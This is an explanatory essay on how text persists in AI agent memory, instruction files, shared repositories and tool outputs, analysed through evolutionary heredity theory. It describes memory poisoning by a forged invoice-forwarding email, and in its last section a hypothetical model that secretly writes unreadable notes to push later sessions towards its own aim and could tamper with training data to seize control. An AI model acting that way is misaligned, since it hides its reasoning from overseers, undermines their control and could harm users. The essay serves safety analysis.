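# Agent memory, shared files and tool outputs as channels through which text is inherited

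## How text outlasts a session and reaches other agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a web browser, a file editor or an email account. Many agents keep notes, read files of standing instructions and work in folders that other people and agents also use. A sentence that enters one agent's work can turn up in a later run of the same agent, or in the work of an agent that had no contact with the sentence's source. Researchers study these routes mostly as a security problem, because attackers can use them. The routes also raise a question from evolutionary theory, which is whether they supply heredity. Heredity here means that a copy resembles its parent text more than it resembles the other texts around it, and selection among texts cannot accumulate without it.

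### Sessions and context

A language model computes each next piece of text from its parameters, which are fixed by training, and its context, which is the text currently available to it. The maximum length of the context is called the context window. Running the model doesn't change its parameters, so once the run ends and the software discards the context, nothing of the exchange remains in the model. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, refers to the "inherent statelessness" of language models and connects it with agents repeatedly making the same reasoning errors.

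A session is one run of an agent, from an empty context to its end or reset. During a session, the software feeds the exchange back to the model at every step, which gives an appearance of memory. If a long task outgrows the context window, the software compacts the exchange by having the model write a summary that replaces the older messages. The summary is also lost when the session ends, unless a program has written it to disk. The *Memory overview* for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, says, "The model only remembers what gets saved to disk".

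*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes internal memory, held in the model's weights and running state, from external memory, such as text records and searchable indices. The channels discussed here are external, and people can read the contents of most of them.

A carrier is any stored object whose text can survive a session and later reach an agent. Zha and Wang (2026) call these "persistent carriers" in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* and include instruction files, long-term memory, daily notes, scheduled-task files, scripts, cached summaries and shared message logs. They compare carriers by who can write to them, whether software reads them automatically, where the text goes when it is read, and whether a write comes before a later read. The destination matters because text that reaches a model can change what the agent does next, while text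 that only a local checking program reads has little effect.

### Writing, storing, reading and acting

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, reduce the whole cycle to two lines. For session number $t$:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

$M_t$ is the state of the memory after session $t$, and $M_0$ is empty. $\tau_t$ is the record of the session, which consists of the user's request $x_t$, the agent's actions, the observation after each action, and the final response. $U$ is the update, which varies by system and can include steps such as extracting facts or merging entries. $\rho$ is retrieval, which selects material for the new request from the memory left by the previous session. The result, $c_t$, goes into the context with the request before the model starts to reason.

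Suppose a phrase occurs in a tool result in session 1. It belongs to $\tau_1$, so $U$ may carry it into $M_1$ in some form. In session 2, the retrieval $\rho$ may or may not select it for $x_2$. If it reaches $c_2$, the model may or may not act on it. The phrase's influence can end at any of these three steps, each of which is handled by a different part of the system.

Retrieving the phrase does not by itself create a second entry in memory, because Yang and colleagues leave the retrieved context out of the record that goes to $U$. They do this to stop old memories from being copied into every new write. A new copy appears only if the agent repeats the phrase in its messages or actions, or if the system works it into another entry. Yang and colleagues call it persistence when later sessions keep retrieving the original entry. They call it propagation, which is the case that resembles reproduction,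 when later writes produce further entries that contain the text.

The two lines describe a memory store best, but they can also describe the other channels. For an instruction file, $\rho$ returns the whole file regardless of $x_t$. In a shared folder, several agents apply their own updates to the same $M$, so one agent may read text from another agent's session.

### Memory stores

A memory store is a database or a folder of notes that an agent writes and from which later sessions retrieve entries. The process starts with extraction, in which a model reads the session's record and writes down what seems worth keeping. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four occasions for a write:

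- Text in the context orders the agent to remember something, and the agent stores the content as given.
- The system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, contains a standing policy to save relevant information, and the model judges what fits.
- Compaction saves part of the session to lasting memory.
- The agent turns a finished task into a skill, a written procedure for similar tasks.

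Dash and colleagues call the explicit instruction a direct write. The other three are inferred writes, because the model's own reasoning determines the content. Exact wording is most likely to survive in a direct write.

How far a memory entry departs from its source also depends on the system's design. Luo and colleagues describe systems that store the record of a session nearly as it happened, systems in which a model first corrects or criticises the record, and systems that draw general rules from many records. Such a rule has many source texts and may not closely resemble any of them. Yang and colleagues trace what has become of a particular text by sorting matches into exact (word for word), transformed (same meaning, new wording) and fragmented (part of the meaning).

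Retrieval commonly works by similarity. The software uses a model to turn each entry into a vector, a long list of numbers. The model is trained to give texts of similar meaning vectors that are close together. The software converts the new request in the same way and returns the closest entries. Luo and colleagues note that some systems also weigh an entry's age and importance. OpenClaw adds keyword matching, which helps with identifiers and code symbols. A note about invoices is therefore retrieved when a task concerns invoices and otherwise goes unused.

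Later the system consolidates: it merges entries, replaces old ones and deletes others. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, warn that facts can drift when a model summarises its memory repeatedly. The framework they propose includes a rule for forgetting, in which an entry's weight falls with time:

$$w(\Delta) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{\Delta}{\eta}\right)^{\kappa}\right)$$

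$\Delta$ is the time since the entry was last successfully retrieved, $\eta$ sets the time scale, and $\kappa$ sets the shape of the curve. The system prunes or archives an entry whose weight falls below a threshold. With $\eta$ at thirty days and $\kappa$ at 1, an entry that no session has retrieved for thirty days has a weight of about 0.37. Each retrieval resets $\Delta$ to zero, so an entry that matches many requests can last indefinitely, whether or not it is true.

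### Instruction files

An instruction file is a text file that the agent software loads into the context at the start of every session. Common names are AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and SOUL.md, where ".md" stands for Markdown, a plain-text format. The file usually holds instructions that a person would otherwise have to repeat, such as how to test a program or what tone to take with customers.

The software loads this file into every session without a search, whatever the task is, and keeps its wording except for anything cut for length. The same sentence in a memory store would reach only sessions whose requests resemble it. Loading the file does not guarantee that the model will follow it, though. *How Claude remembers your project*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, warns users that Claude treats these files as context and may not comply strictly, especially where an instruction is vague or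 conflicts with another.

People write many of these files, but agents can too, either when a user asks or because they have a standing instruction to record what they learn.

### Shared repositories and workspaces

A repository is a project folder under version control, usually with the program git. A commit records a set of changes, and a push sends commits to a copy from which other people can download them. Git preserves a file's text exactly, so a sentence can pass between machines without being rewritten, as it would be in a memory store. Anyone with write access, including an agent, can add text. Most files go unread until an agent opens them, but once colleagues download a commit that contains an instruction file, their agents load that file automatically at the next session.

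Folders without version control can also preserve text between sessions and pass it to other agents on one machine or one network disk. Message channels can carry text to other agents too. Zha and Wang point out that developers design personal agents for a single trusted operator, but users also put them into group chats, where an agent may process messages from other people and agents that weren't addressed to it.

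### Tool outputs and prompt injection

A tool output is the text that a tool returns to the agent that called it, such as a web page, a search result or a file listing. In the formalism it is an observation inside $\tau_t$. It generally arrives word for word, though software may truncate a long result. This channel is the most open to strangers, since anyone who can publish a web page or send an email can write to it.

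A tool's output disappears with the context, but the page or mailbox it came from can remain, and another agent may read it later. Whatever the first agent wrote down can also remain.

In a prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Researchers call it indirect when the text comes through a document, a message or a tool rather than from the user. Dash and colleagues say models are vulnerable because the system prompt, the user's request, old memories and tool outputs all reach them as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models process), with no structural boundary between instructions and data.

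False or hostile text can have lasting effects once an agent stores it. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory that obeys the email may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the statement as a preference and forward all later invoices, long after the email has left the context. Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile text into a carrier so that it influences later sessions. Yang and colleagues found that all five memory systems they tested were susceptible to it.

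The four channels compare as follows.

| Channel | Who can write | Verbatim or rewritten | How the text reaches a context | Who else reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory store | The agent, often on the prompting of text it has read; the user | Mostly rewritten, sometimes several times | By search when a request resembles the entry; in some products a short index loads automatically | Later sessions of the same agent; in some products, other agents on the project |
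| Instruction file | People, and agents where the user or the software allows it | Verbatim, up to a length limit | Automatically, at the start of the session | Every agent that works in the folder and supports the format |
| Shared repository or workspace | Anyone with write access, agents included | Verbatim | On demand, when an agent opens the file | All people and agents with access |
| Tool output | Whoever controls the source, including web publishers and email senders | Verbatim as a rule, sometimes cut | During the session, when the agent calls the tool | Any agent that consults the same source |

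### What three current products allow

OpenClaw keeps nearly everything in one folder of Markdown files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes these files as what defines an agent's behaviour, and the lab, which runs several such agents, reports that they document what they learn. The developers list the standard files in OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*:

| File | Contents | When it loads |
|---|---|---|
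| AGENTS.md | Operating rules, use of memory, notes on local tools | Every session |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone, boundaries | Every session |
| USER.md (optional) | The user's preferences, as directives | Every session, up to 4,000 characters |
| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name and style | Set during the first run |
| MEMORY.md (optional) | Lasting facts and decisions | Start of private sessions, not in group chats |
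| memory/ (one file per day) | Detailed daily notes | Today's and yesterday's after a plain reset; otherwise by search |
| BOOT.md | Optional startup checklist | When the main program starts, if the user enables it |

A skills folder holds procedures. The layout changes quickly: an earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* still had separate TOOLS.md and HEARTBEAT.md files.

The agent may write to most of this. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the starting text for the main instruction file, directs an agent that has learned a lesson to update AGENTS.md or the relevant skill. The agent may also commit and push its own changes without asking. It can therefore edit the rules for its own next session and send them to a shared copy.

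Several filters control what enters the memory files. A scheduled process that the developers call dreaming scores candidate notes and moves some of them into MEMORY.md. To qualify, a note must have been recalled often enough and by enough different queries. The process excludes material from untrusted sources. Before compaction, the software gives the agent a silent turn to save important points to the daily note. During that turn, the software rejects paragraphs copied exactly from the existing note but does not detect paraphrases.

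OpenClaw users can import memory files from the agents Claude Code, Codex and Hermes. OpenClaw keeps these files in a separate, searchable folder and does not merge them into MEMORY.md.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the user usually writes CLAUDE.md, though Claude can draft it or add a line on request. Claude also keeps notes, which Anthropic calls auto memory, on the user, corrections, the state of the project and where to find outside information. Each session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory index, whichever comes first, and Claude opens the more detailed notes as needed. The notes stay on one machine and last until the user or Claude edits or deletes them. A team can share a project's CLAUDE.md through version control.

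According to Anthropic, recent versions of Claude Code also read AGENTS.md by default if they find no CLAUDE.md in the working folder or above it. Earlier versions needed an explicit import. Text that another company's agent wrote can now enter a Claude session word for word without an extra step from the user.

GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, is designed to share memory among agents, which write short entries as they work. Facts about a repository are available to everyone who has the feature for that repository, while personal preferences stay with one user (GitHub, *Copilot Memory*). Storing a repository fact requires write access to the repository (Microsoft, *Use memory with agents in VS Code*). GitHub (2026) opened the feature to all paying users as a preview in January, and in March it announced that the feature was now on by default for individual subscribers (GitHub, *Copilot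 Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026).

In an engineering post, GitHub (2026) illustrates sharing between agents with a naming rule for log files. The code-review agent notices the rule while reviewing a proposed change. The coding agent later applies it to a new service, and the command-line agent uses it to find the right log. Copilot checks memory entries against the current code before using them and drops them after 28 days, though a repository's owners can delete them sooner. Claude Code's notes have no comparable expiry date.

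### From a web page to a second agent

An invented example shows how the channels connect. A software library's documentation site includes the sentence "Version 4 needs the time zone set before the tests run." A developer asks an OpenClaw agent, whose workspace is also the team's repository, why the tests fail. The agent fetches the page, and the sentence enters the session unchanged as a tool output.

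The agent sets the time zone and the tests pass. In its daily note it writes, "Tests failed until I set the time zone," leaving out the version number. Following the template, it also records the lesson in AGENTS.md as a rule: "Always set the time zone before running tests." Then it commits and pushes the file.

The next morning a colleague downloads the changes and starts Claude Code in her copy of the repository. The repository has no CLAUDE.md, so the software loads AGENTS.md, and a second agent, from a different maker, reads the rule before its first task. This agent has no access to the session that produced the rule, and the file doesn't cite the web page. If version 5 of the library drops the requirement, the rule stays in the file until someone removes it.

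The wording changed only when a model wrote the note and the rule; committing, downloading and loading the file copied it unchanged. If a hop is one passage of a text from one agent or session to the next, the rule has so far made one hop to another agent. If a hundred colleagues downloaded the same file, their agents would be a hundred more readers of the same text. New text would derive from the rule only if one of those agents wrote it down again somewhere else.

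## What heredity requires of copied text

The time-zone rule in the last example reached a second agent and could have reached many more. Whether that counts as inheritance depends on conditions that biologists worked out for organisms but stated abstractly enough to apply to populations of notes or files.

### Conditions for evolution by natural selection

The usual starting point is a list by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

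- Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
- Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
- Parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more (heritable fitness).

The population evolves while all three hold. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and mentioned culture as one that would suffice. He did not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. He also applied the principles to molecules, describing experiments in which RNA evolved in a solution containing a copying enzyme because occasional mistakes produced variants that replicated faster than the original.

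Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, showed that the third principle is too strong, because the trait has to be heritable but fitness doesn't. Suppose height is heritable and tall individuals have more offspring than short ones. The next generation will be taller on average even if height makes no difference to reproduction from then on. Lewontin's later wording avoids the problem by requiring that offspring resemble their parents and other relatives more than they resemble unrelated individuals.

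Godfrey-Smith stresses that this resemblance is comparative. Given the other conditions, it is enough that parent and offspring are more alike than two randomly chosen individuals from different generations. No fixed degree of fidelity short of 100% is enough in every population. Suppose a team's agents all fill in the same template, so that any two notes share 90% of their words. If a note based on an older one also shares 90% with it, there is no heredity, despite the close match. On another team, two random notes might share 10% of their words, while a note shares 30% with its source. In that case there is heredity even though the copying is poor.

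Rewriting a note to improve it doesn't rule out natural selection in agent memory, and neither does a user's deliberate choice of the better of two files. When a model rewrites a note this way, the variation isn't random. Godfrey-Smith allows such directed variation, though selection may then explain less of the outcome. He also sees no theoretically important line between natural and artificial selection.

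Godfrey-Smith quotes a requirement from the biologist John Endler that is harder to meet. The relationship between parents and offspring must be at least partly independent of the environment they share. Two agents that run on the same model and face the same failing test may write almost the same note without reading each other's, just as two plants may look alike because they grow in the same poor soil.

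### Persisting and leaving copies

A text can last for years without reproducing. Godfrey-Smith discusses a population in which nobody reproduces and type B individuals die of disease faster than type A. The proportion of A rises, but he regards such culling as only part of natural selection and not sufficient by itself.

Memory software handles old entries mostly by culling, which can only select among entries that already exist. Selection alone can still change the makeup of a store. If a store holds 50 entries of each of two kinds, and a clean-up deletes 10 of the first kind and 40 of the second, the first kind goes from half of the store to 80% of it without any agent writing anything.

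A downloaded file becomes an offspring when people or agents can edit, delete and copy it independently of the original. For example, if a team starts its own project from another team's repository and then maintains its own copy of AGENTS.md, that copy is an offspring. If software keeps replacing a downloaded file with the latest shared version, the file is still the same text with one more reader.

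### What the reproducing unit is

The unit that reproduces could be a sentence, a file or a whole agent. A sentence reproduces when an agent reads it in one project and writes it into another project's notes. A file reproduces when someone copies it to start a separate file. An agent reproduces, in a loose sense, when its owner duplicates its workspace, including its persona and memory, and runs the duplicate as a second agent.

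Philosophers of biology distinguish the thing that gets copied, the replicator, from the thing on which selection acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* defines an interactor as an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, so that some replicators leave more copies than others. A sentence may be the replicator while the file is the interactor. If a user deletes an instruction file because they find it makes an agent slow, they delete its good sentences along with the bad ones.

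Selection on the parts can oppose selection on the whole. Lewontin describes a mutant particle in the fungus *Aspergillus* that displaces the normal particle inside a cell, although a fungus with only the mutant particle dies. An instruction in AGENTS.md to record every lesson there could behave similarly. Agents following it would add lines until the file became too long to be useful and its owner replaced it.

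Copied text also raises the question of whether its wording or its meaning reproduces. In *Gene and Meme*, a survey of the idea that culture consists of replicators, Blackmore (2024) asks this about a joke that people retell in their own words. She thinks the question needs no general answer, and mentions Daniel Dennett's suggestion that the unit is the smallest element that replicates reliably and abundantly. In agents' notes, that is usually a single rule or fact, because files mix lines of different origin and models tend to revise them one item at a time. A researcher can then measure each trait of the item separately, since the instruction to set the time zone may survive when the version number doesn't.

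### Heritability and the breeder's equation

Heritability measures how far differences between parents reappear as differences between their offspring. Where each offspring has one parent, it is the slope of the line that best predicts a trait in the offspring from the same trait in the parent:

$$h^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z_{\text{parent}}, z_{\text{offspring}})}{\operatorname{Var}(z_{\text{parent}})}$$

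Here $z$ is the value of the trait. A slope of 1 means that differences between parents reappear in full, and a slope of 0 means that they vanish. The breeder's equation then predicts how far selection will shift the average in one generation:

$$R = h^2 S$$

$S$ is the average of the parents that reproduce, weighted by their number of offspring, minus the average of all potential parents. $R$ is the response, the change in the average from one generation to the next.

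As an illustration, take four notes of different lengths. Several agents each write a new note after reading one of them.

| Length of the parent note (words) | Average length of the notes written from it (words) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 38 |
| 40 | 46 |
| 60 | 54 |
| 80 | 62 |

An extra 20 words in the parent produce an extra 8 words in the offspring, so $h^2$ is 0.4. The four parents average 50 words. If agents copy only the two longest notes, the reproducing parents average 70 words and $S$ is 20. The equation predicts a response of 8 words, and the offspring of those two notes do average 58. If the agents had written about 50 words regardless of what they read, the slope would be 0 and the preference for long notes would have no effect on the next generation.

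The equation assumes that copying alone doesn't shift the average. If the model also cut 10 words from every new note, the average would fall by 2 words even though selection favoured longer notes. The slope would still be 0.4, so length can be heritable even when the average falls. The average could also rise without selection if the model added words when copying.

Shared circumstances can inflate the slope. If one project needs long notes and another needs short ones, parent and offspring notes will be similar in length even without copying. Comparing notes within one project reduces the problem. A better test is to give agents with the same task different, randomly chosen parent notes and see whether their own notes differ accordingly.

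### Fidelity over many hops

A slope describes one generation, but losses multiply. If a trait has the same chance $f$ of surviving each hop, and nothing restores it after a loss, its chance of surviving $n$ hops is

$$F_n = f^n$$

With $f$ at 0.95, about 0.60 remains after ten hops and less than half after fourteen. With $f$ at 0.5, about 0.001 remains after ten. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) do the same calculation for an agent that modifies itself and loses 1% of its compliance with safety rules in each generation. After 50 generations, it has lost about 40%. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and were not measured.

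A path with many steps may have few lossy ones. If a model rewrites a rule once and git then copies it through twenty repositories, only the rewrite carries much risk of changing it. The formula also fails if something restores lost traits. For example, a model that recognises a garbled command may write the correct one.

### Copies per copy and the error threshold

The next quantity is the expected number of new copies that each copy leads to, counting only those that keep the trait. Suppose 20 later sessions retrieve a note, and in one out of ten the agent writes a new note based on it, which makes two new notes. If 60% of new notes keep the trait, each note leads to an average of 1.2 new notes with the trait, and in the tenth generation there are about six on average. If only 40% keep it, the average is 0.8, and the expected number of notes with the trait shrinks each generation.

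An average of more than one successful copy per note doesn't guarantee survival, because a line that starts from a single note can die out by chance. If the number of successful copies per note follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.2, the line still dies out about 69% of the time.

A comparison between notes also has to include how quickly agents copy them, not just how many copies each one leaves. Godfrey-Smith compares two types of organism that each leave exactly two offspring, but one type divides every day and the other every two days. After ten days, one founder of the fast type has 1,024 descendants and one founder of the slow type has 32.

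The error threshold applies to competition between versions. The chemist Manfred Eigen derived it in 1971 for self-copying molecules. Suppose a text has $L$ words, each with a chance $q$ of being right in the copy, and any wrong word destroys its advantage. If the best version produces $\sigma$ times as many copies as the average of the other versions, it keeps its place in the population only if

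$$\sigma q^L > 1$$

If the best version is twice as productive and copying gets 1 word in 100 wrong, the text can be up to about 69 words long. At 1 wrong word in 1,000, the limit is about 693. Above the limit, errors destroy the best version faster than selection can replace it.

When models rewrite text, it makes more sense to count the parts that matter than the words, because a paraphrase may change nearly every word of a note and leave its advantage intact. If each essential part of a rule survives rewriting with probability 0.9, a rule with five such parts passes intact 59% of the time, and a rule with eight passes intact 43% of the time. A rule twice as productive as its rivals must pass intact more than half the time to persist, so the eight-part rule would be lost. Short, simple rules can therefore persist in a channel that is too unreliable for elaborate ones.

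### Copying or reconstruction

These tools assume that a copy gets its features from its parent. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued in 2000 that most cultural transmission works differently. Blackmore recounts his example of two drawings, a random scribble and a slightly crooked five-pointed star. When people copy the scribble in a chain, each from the last, it degenerates, but copies of the star tend towards a regular star because everybody already knows what one looks like. Sperber concluded that people produce such items again and again without really copying them, so the items aren't replicators. A cultural attractor is a form towards which texts or drawings drift when people repeatedly reconstruct them, whatever the starting point.

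Richard Dawkins, who introduced the idea of cultural replicators, saw the star as a case of high fidelity, since people who recognise the shape can correct errors. He also remarked that an observer could put the scribbles, but not the stars, in the order people drew them. This difference is what matters for heredity. A late star closely resembles the one before it, but it resembles all the others just as closely, so resemblance doesn't show which star was copied from which.

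Language models might be especially prone to this, because many agents use the same model and so share its habits of phrasing. If every note about failing tests turns into the advice to "check the configuration first", the notes will be almost identical, but the slope of offspring on parent will be close to zero. Measuring how strong this pull is in actual models requires copying experiments.

Blackmore describes a distinction she takes from the philosopher Maarten Boudry. Sometimes a message only triggers something the receiver already had. At other times the receiver uses prior knowledge to decode something new, and Boudry counts this as replication however complicated the decoding is. The distinction is easy to test in an agent, because one can run the same session without the note. An agent might well advise checking the configuration without having read that advice, but it is very unlikely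 to come up with a particular invented email address.

Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd replied to Sperber's line of argument in 2002 with mathematical models of cultural change. They accepted for the sake of argument that ideas vary continuously, that people transmit them inaccurately and that attractors reshape them, and asked whether selection would then fail. In one model with several strong attractors, each idea soon ends up near one of them, so the population behaves as if it contained a few distinct types. A weak preference among those types then determines the outcome. In another model, individuals copy very inaccurately, yet the population as a whole keeps its traditions. In a third, improvements accumulate under certain conditions even though transmission is incomplete.

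In an invented example of the argument about attractors, notes on testing drift towards one of two forms, "use a fake server" or "use a live server". A new note takes the same form as its parent 95% of the time and otherwise switches. If agents copy the first form 1.2 times as often as the second, its share settles at about 77%, compared with 50% without the preference. This happens even if the copies keep none of the parent's wording, as long as they usually take the same form.

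With a single attractor, the copies would have no such difference to inherit. Sperber's objection is therefore strongest where every starting point leads to the same text, and Henrich and Boyd's reply is strongest where several forms are stable and the parent influences which one results. Even then, selection can only choose among forms the model already tends to produce. For something new to build up, some details that the model wouldn't have supplied must survive copying.

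### Why perfect copying also stops evolution

Perfect copying would remove the problem of reconstruction, but it would also produce no new versions of a text. Selection can still sort existing versions when every copy is exact, but it has nothing left to act on once only one version remains.

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, studied heredity in language models that reproduce. A model that copies its own parameter file makes an exact duplicate, so its line cannot evolve. Hintze therefore built very small models that reproduce through text. Each has a genome, a string of program code. Running the code trains a new model to reproduce the string from memory. The surrounding software then prompts the new model to write out the string one byte at a time. The software picks each byte at random according to the model's probabilities, so errors occur and become mutations in the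 next genome.

The first genome had 1,791 bytes. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mutation in the others broke the program. Hintze then added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the program ignores, to test whether a harmless mutation would be inherited. In one offspring, the word "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and the program still worked. All 20 of that mutant's offspring carried the change, as did all 20 offspring of one of them.

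This is unusually clean evidence of heredity. The altered word gave no advantage, so selection cannot explain why it stayed. A model wouldn't drift towards it either, and its only source was the parent's text.

Hintze then started a population of 100 from an ancestor that made exact copies only about 5.5% of the time. Each member had a fixed amount of computing to divide between its own training and producing offspring. After 16 generations, the rate of exact copying was 92%. Two mutations accounted for the improvement, and the second arose in a line that already had the first. In the last generation, all 88 members that could reproduce carried both. This demonstrates that cumulative selection can happen in such a system, but one population isn't enough to estimate how often it would.

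In another design the parameters were the genome, and a line of code altered them at random in each generation. At the highest of four mutation rates most populations died out, but twelve stopped changing because, in each, two stray characters had turned the mutating line into a comment. Models with this defect copied themselves exactly. They took over because none of their offspring had fatal mutations, and adaptation then ended. When Hintze gave no credit for offspring identical to their parent, all 80 populations he tried went extinct.

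In the design that adapted best, the code made 64 letters of the genome vary from parent to offspring while the rest mostly stayed the same. Those letters controlled play in a simple game of catching falling blocks, and the line reached a perfect score after 107 steps. In Hintze's other lines, text that was not under selection decayed. One genome stored 100 facts, and 26 of them had mutated after 300 steps.

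Hintze's models had between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters and did little except memorise their genomes. An agent that reads a note already runs on a large trained model, which it doesn't get from the note. The rates will therefore not apply to agents, but the tension between fidelity and variation should. Git copies files exactly, so it preserves differences, but new ones arise only when someone edits a file. A memory store that rewrites everything constantly produces new versions and may lose them just as quickly. Among the channels in use, an instruction file that agents copy whole and edit one line at a time is closest to the design that worked.

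### Whether agent memory is Lamarckian

Some security researchers expect agents to inherit more reliably than organisms do. Lin and colleagues describe memory inheritance in self-modifying agents as Lamarckian, meaning that offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life, and say this happens "without recombination or dilution". If that were generally true, most worries about fidelity would disappear.

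The Lamarckian part is reasonable if the agent is the unit. An agent learns something during a session and writes it down, and its successor starts with that knowledge. Blackmore points out that the label depends on a distinction between inherited information and the body it builds. She was born with two fingers fused, but her children have normal hands, because she passed on her genes and not the shape of her hand. If the text is the unit, there may be no such distinction. An agent that improves a sentence and passes it on has simply produced a mutated sentence.

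Selection still operates when acquired traits are inherited. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares mathematical models of a population after its environment has changed. In the Darwinian model, behaviour is fixed at birth, and adaptation can take arbitrarily long if few individuals start with the best behaviour. In the Lamarckian model, individuals also learn and pass on the improvement, so adaptation no longer depends on those few. Natural selection acts on the population in both models.

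Lam and colleagues also describe agents that compress many records into one rule. "Without recombination" doesn't fit these agents, because such a rule has many parents. Lin and colleagues themselves describe a component of Hermes, an open-source agent, that merges skills contributed by several agents.

The claim about dilution is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which describes a memory pipeline that begins by distilling raw experience into an entry. The paper also warns that as an agent accumulates memories about completing tasks, they can overwrite or dilute memories relevant to safety, and that near-duplicates may cause the software to merge or prune an important entry. Merging can remove variation quickly. If every new note were the average of two notes picked at random, the variance of a trait would halve in each generation, leaving about 3% after five generations.

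Lin and colleagues' remark is right on a narrower reading. A child receives half of each parent's genes, whereas an agent that starts from a complete snapshot of another's memory receives everything in it. The remark comes from a discussion of privacy, and it holds for private data in a snapshot, but not for memory that a model summarises at each handover. They also say that poisoned memories spread without any selection to preserve them. This may be true of an exact handover, but Hintze's unselected facts gradually decayed over many inexact ones.

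Designers can choose whether agents inherit notes from earlier generations, and doing so can do harm. *EvoPool* (2026) tests a system that evolves a pool of programs for labelling text. Normally its agents start afresh in every generation and only the pool carries over. When they also received a short note of lessons from earlier generations, the score on a chemistry task fell from 0.583 to 0.569 out of 1, and with a fuller memory it fell to 0.543. This was one task with one model, and the smaller gap could easily be noise. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that inherited experience is an advantage.

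### Four questions for any channel

The conditions and the objections to them lead to four questions that one can put to any of the channels.

1. **Did the parent cause the copy?** Similar wording is weak evidence when the agents share a model and a task. The best test is to remove the parent text, or replace it with another, and see whether the later text changes. In a deployed system, version histories and retrieval logs can show whether the agent had read the parent before it wrote, and an odd detail such as a misspelling can serve as a marker.

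2. **Do copies inherit the differences between parents?** An experiment with a single starting text can measure how much of it survives but cannot answer this. It takes at least two different parents in the same circumstances, and copies that each resemble their own parent more than the other one.

3. **Do the differences affect copying?** Agents have to write new copies of one version more often, or sooner, than of another, and those copies have to be capable of leaving copies in turn. If versions differ only in how long they escape deletion, the process is culling.

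4. **Can changes accumulate?** A second change has to arise in a text that already has the first, and later copies have to keep both. This requires a chain of copies. A thousand copies of one master file do not form one, because an edit to any of them goes no further unless someone copies the edited version.

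## The argument that memory will favour text that spreads itself

Some notes may spread widely simply because they lead the agents that read them to pass them on. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) that long-term memory could favour such notes and that some of them would be dangerous. "Memetic" refers to ideas that spread by copying, and misaligned values are aims that conflict with what a model's developer intended.

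### The argument step by step

The argument has five premises:

1. Developers will give models a memory that lasts across many tasks and that many sessions share, because it is useful. An agent may need to know the history of a large codebase, for example, or what people decided in an old discussion.
2. A model that behaves well almost everywhere will occasionally take up a misaligned aim in some unusual context.
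3. If the aim concerns the distant future, the session has a reason to write it into memory, because later sessions that share the aim can work towards it. An aim that ends with the current task gives no such reason.
4. Later sessions read the note, and some of them adopt the aim.
5. Those sessions have the same reason to write, so the aim becomes more common or stronger, until the model pursues it in most contexts.

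Redwood Research gives the example of a model that sometimes dislikes how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. Usually the model responds in a short-sighted way, such as by replacing meaningless filler text with more pleasant filler. Occasionally it writes a prominent note, in a form people can't read, to make later sessions more inclined to improve AI welfare. It does this secretly because it expects the developer to refuse on grounds of cost. Over time the concern could grow strong enough to motivate the model to take power over the company, for instance by tampering with the training data of future models. Redwood Research adds that the model's motives might be justifiable in this case.

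A small calculation separates the premises. Suppose a note reaches $r$ later sessions before it disappears, a share $a$ of those sessions adopts its aim, and a share $w$ of the adopters writes a new note. Each note then leads to an average of

$$m = r\,a\,w$$

new notes. With invented figures of 40 for $r$ and 0.05 for $a$, two sessions adopt the aim. A note about pleasant filler gives them little reason to write, so $w$ might be 0.01 and $m$ 0.02. A note about winning over later sessions might have $w$ at 0.6 and $m$ at 1.2, enough to grow.

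The third premise supports only a high value of $w$. It gives no reason to expect a high value of $a$, because a session that reads the note doesn't yet have the aim it expresses and could ignore the note or report it. The welfare example partly avoids this problem by assuming a concern the model is already inclined to have.

### Earlier versions

Redwood Research lists several precursors, including *Machines vs. Memes*, a 2022 project from the AI Safety Camp. The project proposed that selection among ideas is separate from two processes alignment researchers already discussed: training, which selects a model's parameters, and any optimising the trained model does for itself. An idea that spreads well among AI systems might serve neither the developer's goal nor the model's.

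The closest precursor to this argument is Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025). Herd argues that an agent that stores a new belief may apply its old values differently, as a child may become vegetarian on learning where meat comes from. This doesn't require a population of notes. An agent whose values are to be helpful, harmless and honest to people might conclude that "people" includes some animals or AI systems. If it stores that conclusion, later sessions will apply the same values to a different group.

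Herd also expects an agent that reflects on its beliefs and values to make them more coherent, which he calls value crystallization. He leaves open whether the end state would be good or bad, and whether it would depend on the path taken or be predictable from the starting model. Heredity depends on the second question, because differences between early notes would disappear if a model reached the same values whatever its history.

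### Gradual and sudden spread

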